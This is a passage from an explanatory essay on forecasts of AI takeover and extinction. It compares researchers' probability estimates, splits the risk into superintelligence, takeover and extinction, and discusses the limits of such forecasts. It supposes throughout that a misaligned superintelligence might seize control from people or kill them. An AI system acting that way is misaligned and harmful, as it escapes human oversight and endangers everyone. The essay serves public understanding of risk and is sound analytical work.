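| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Within three years | "High risk" |
| Buck Shlegeris | Misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | Within a year | Maybe 20% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |

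Forbes Australia reported Christiano's three-year warning, from a lecture in Toronto in November. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano has also said that a takeover could come within 6–12 months. That describes how soon it might happen, not his best guess of when it will.

The figure easiest to misread is the 20 per cent from Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. It includes people whose lives are disrupted by a war or a released bioweapon, so it is much broader than extinction. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes it in full but treats it as agreeing with Hubinger's estimate, then asks how anybody could stay calm with a 10–50 per cent chance of extinction next year. Nobody in the table has given that estimate.

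Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gives a more than 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at 10 per cent or more and calls this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

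Kokotajlo expects AIs to keep making AI research more productive, even with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, until ten years of progress takes only a few months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin to give it more than a 10–20 per cent chance in the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Marcus disagrees about the later steps. He accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he doesn't believe they are trying to take over or will be soon. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that even if machines were trying to take over, nobody has convincingly explained how they would get from there to killing everyone. He thinks people at AI companies know a lot about their technology but very little about war. On this view, Hubinger's job makes him much better placed to report what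 Anthropic's staff believe than to judge how hard humans are to exterminate.

### Multiplying the chances

These estimates can be combined by multiplying the chance of superintelligence before a given date, the chance that it leads to a takeover, and the chance that the takeover leads to extinction. Suppose the chance of superintelligence before 2029 is 50 per cent, roughly the low end of Kokotajlo's view, and the chance that it leads to a takeover is also 50 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration. With Greenblatt's 25 per cent for the last step, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent.

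The next three rows of this table each change one number:

| | Superintelligence before 2029 | Takeover, if so | Extinction, if so | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Erdil's chance of superintelligence | 20% | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Takeover unlikely | 50% | 5% | 25% | 0.6% |
| Extinction nearly certain after takeover | 50% | 50% | 90% | 22.5% |

The public argument is mostly about dates, but Erdil and Kokotajlo's disagreement about them changes the answer by a factor of only two and a half. They said the difference wasn't huge, and it shrinks if the deadline moves to 2050, since Erdil's median for full automation is well before then. Disagreement about whether a superintelligence would take over can easily change the answer tenfold, and a later deadline doesn't shrink it. So the most important question is whether developers can give such an AI the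 goals they intend or, failing that, keep control of it.

The result is the chance that a superintelligence built before 2029 causes human extinction at any time afterwards. The total risk would be higher, because superintelligence might also arrive later. The result also includes extinction by means other than the industrial expansion that ends *AI 2027*. Greenblatt attributes 15 of his 25 percentage points to that expansion, so the chance of that ending would be about 4 per cent on the starting figures.

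The estimates also have to be consistent with each other. Many members of the 2026 panel thought faster progress was more dangerous because it left people less time to adapt. If so, someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 should probably lower the chance of takeover as well as change the date. Combining an optimist's estimate of timing with a pessimist's estimate of control can give a result that neither would accept.

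### What the estimates are worth

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. Survival would also provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. If one person gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 0.1 per cent, survival through the decade would favour the second forecast by a ratio of only 0.999 to 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1.

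Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how people are asked to express them. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, respondents gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less because they were more used to probabilities. That is probably right, but even an effect a thousand times smaller could make an estimate of 1 per cent ten times too high or too low.

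I therefore give little weight to the difference between 5 per cent and 10 per cent in any of these estimates, and more to the reasons behind them. Giving a probability forces people to say which event they mean, and splitting it into steps shows what evidence would change their minds. The first step, the arrival of superintelligence, will be easier to check soon. Kokotajlo expects it in 2027, while Erdil expects that year's AIs to be able to beat any video game and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. By the end of 2027 it should be clear which of them was closer, but even an accurate forecast wouldn't show that the forecaster understood what a superintelligence would want.

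People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high.
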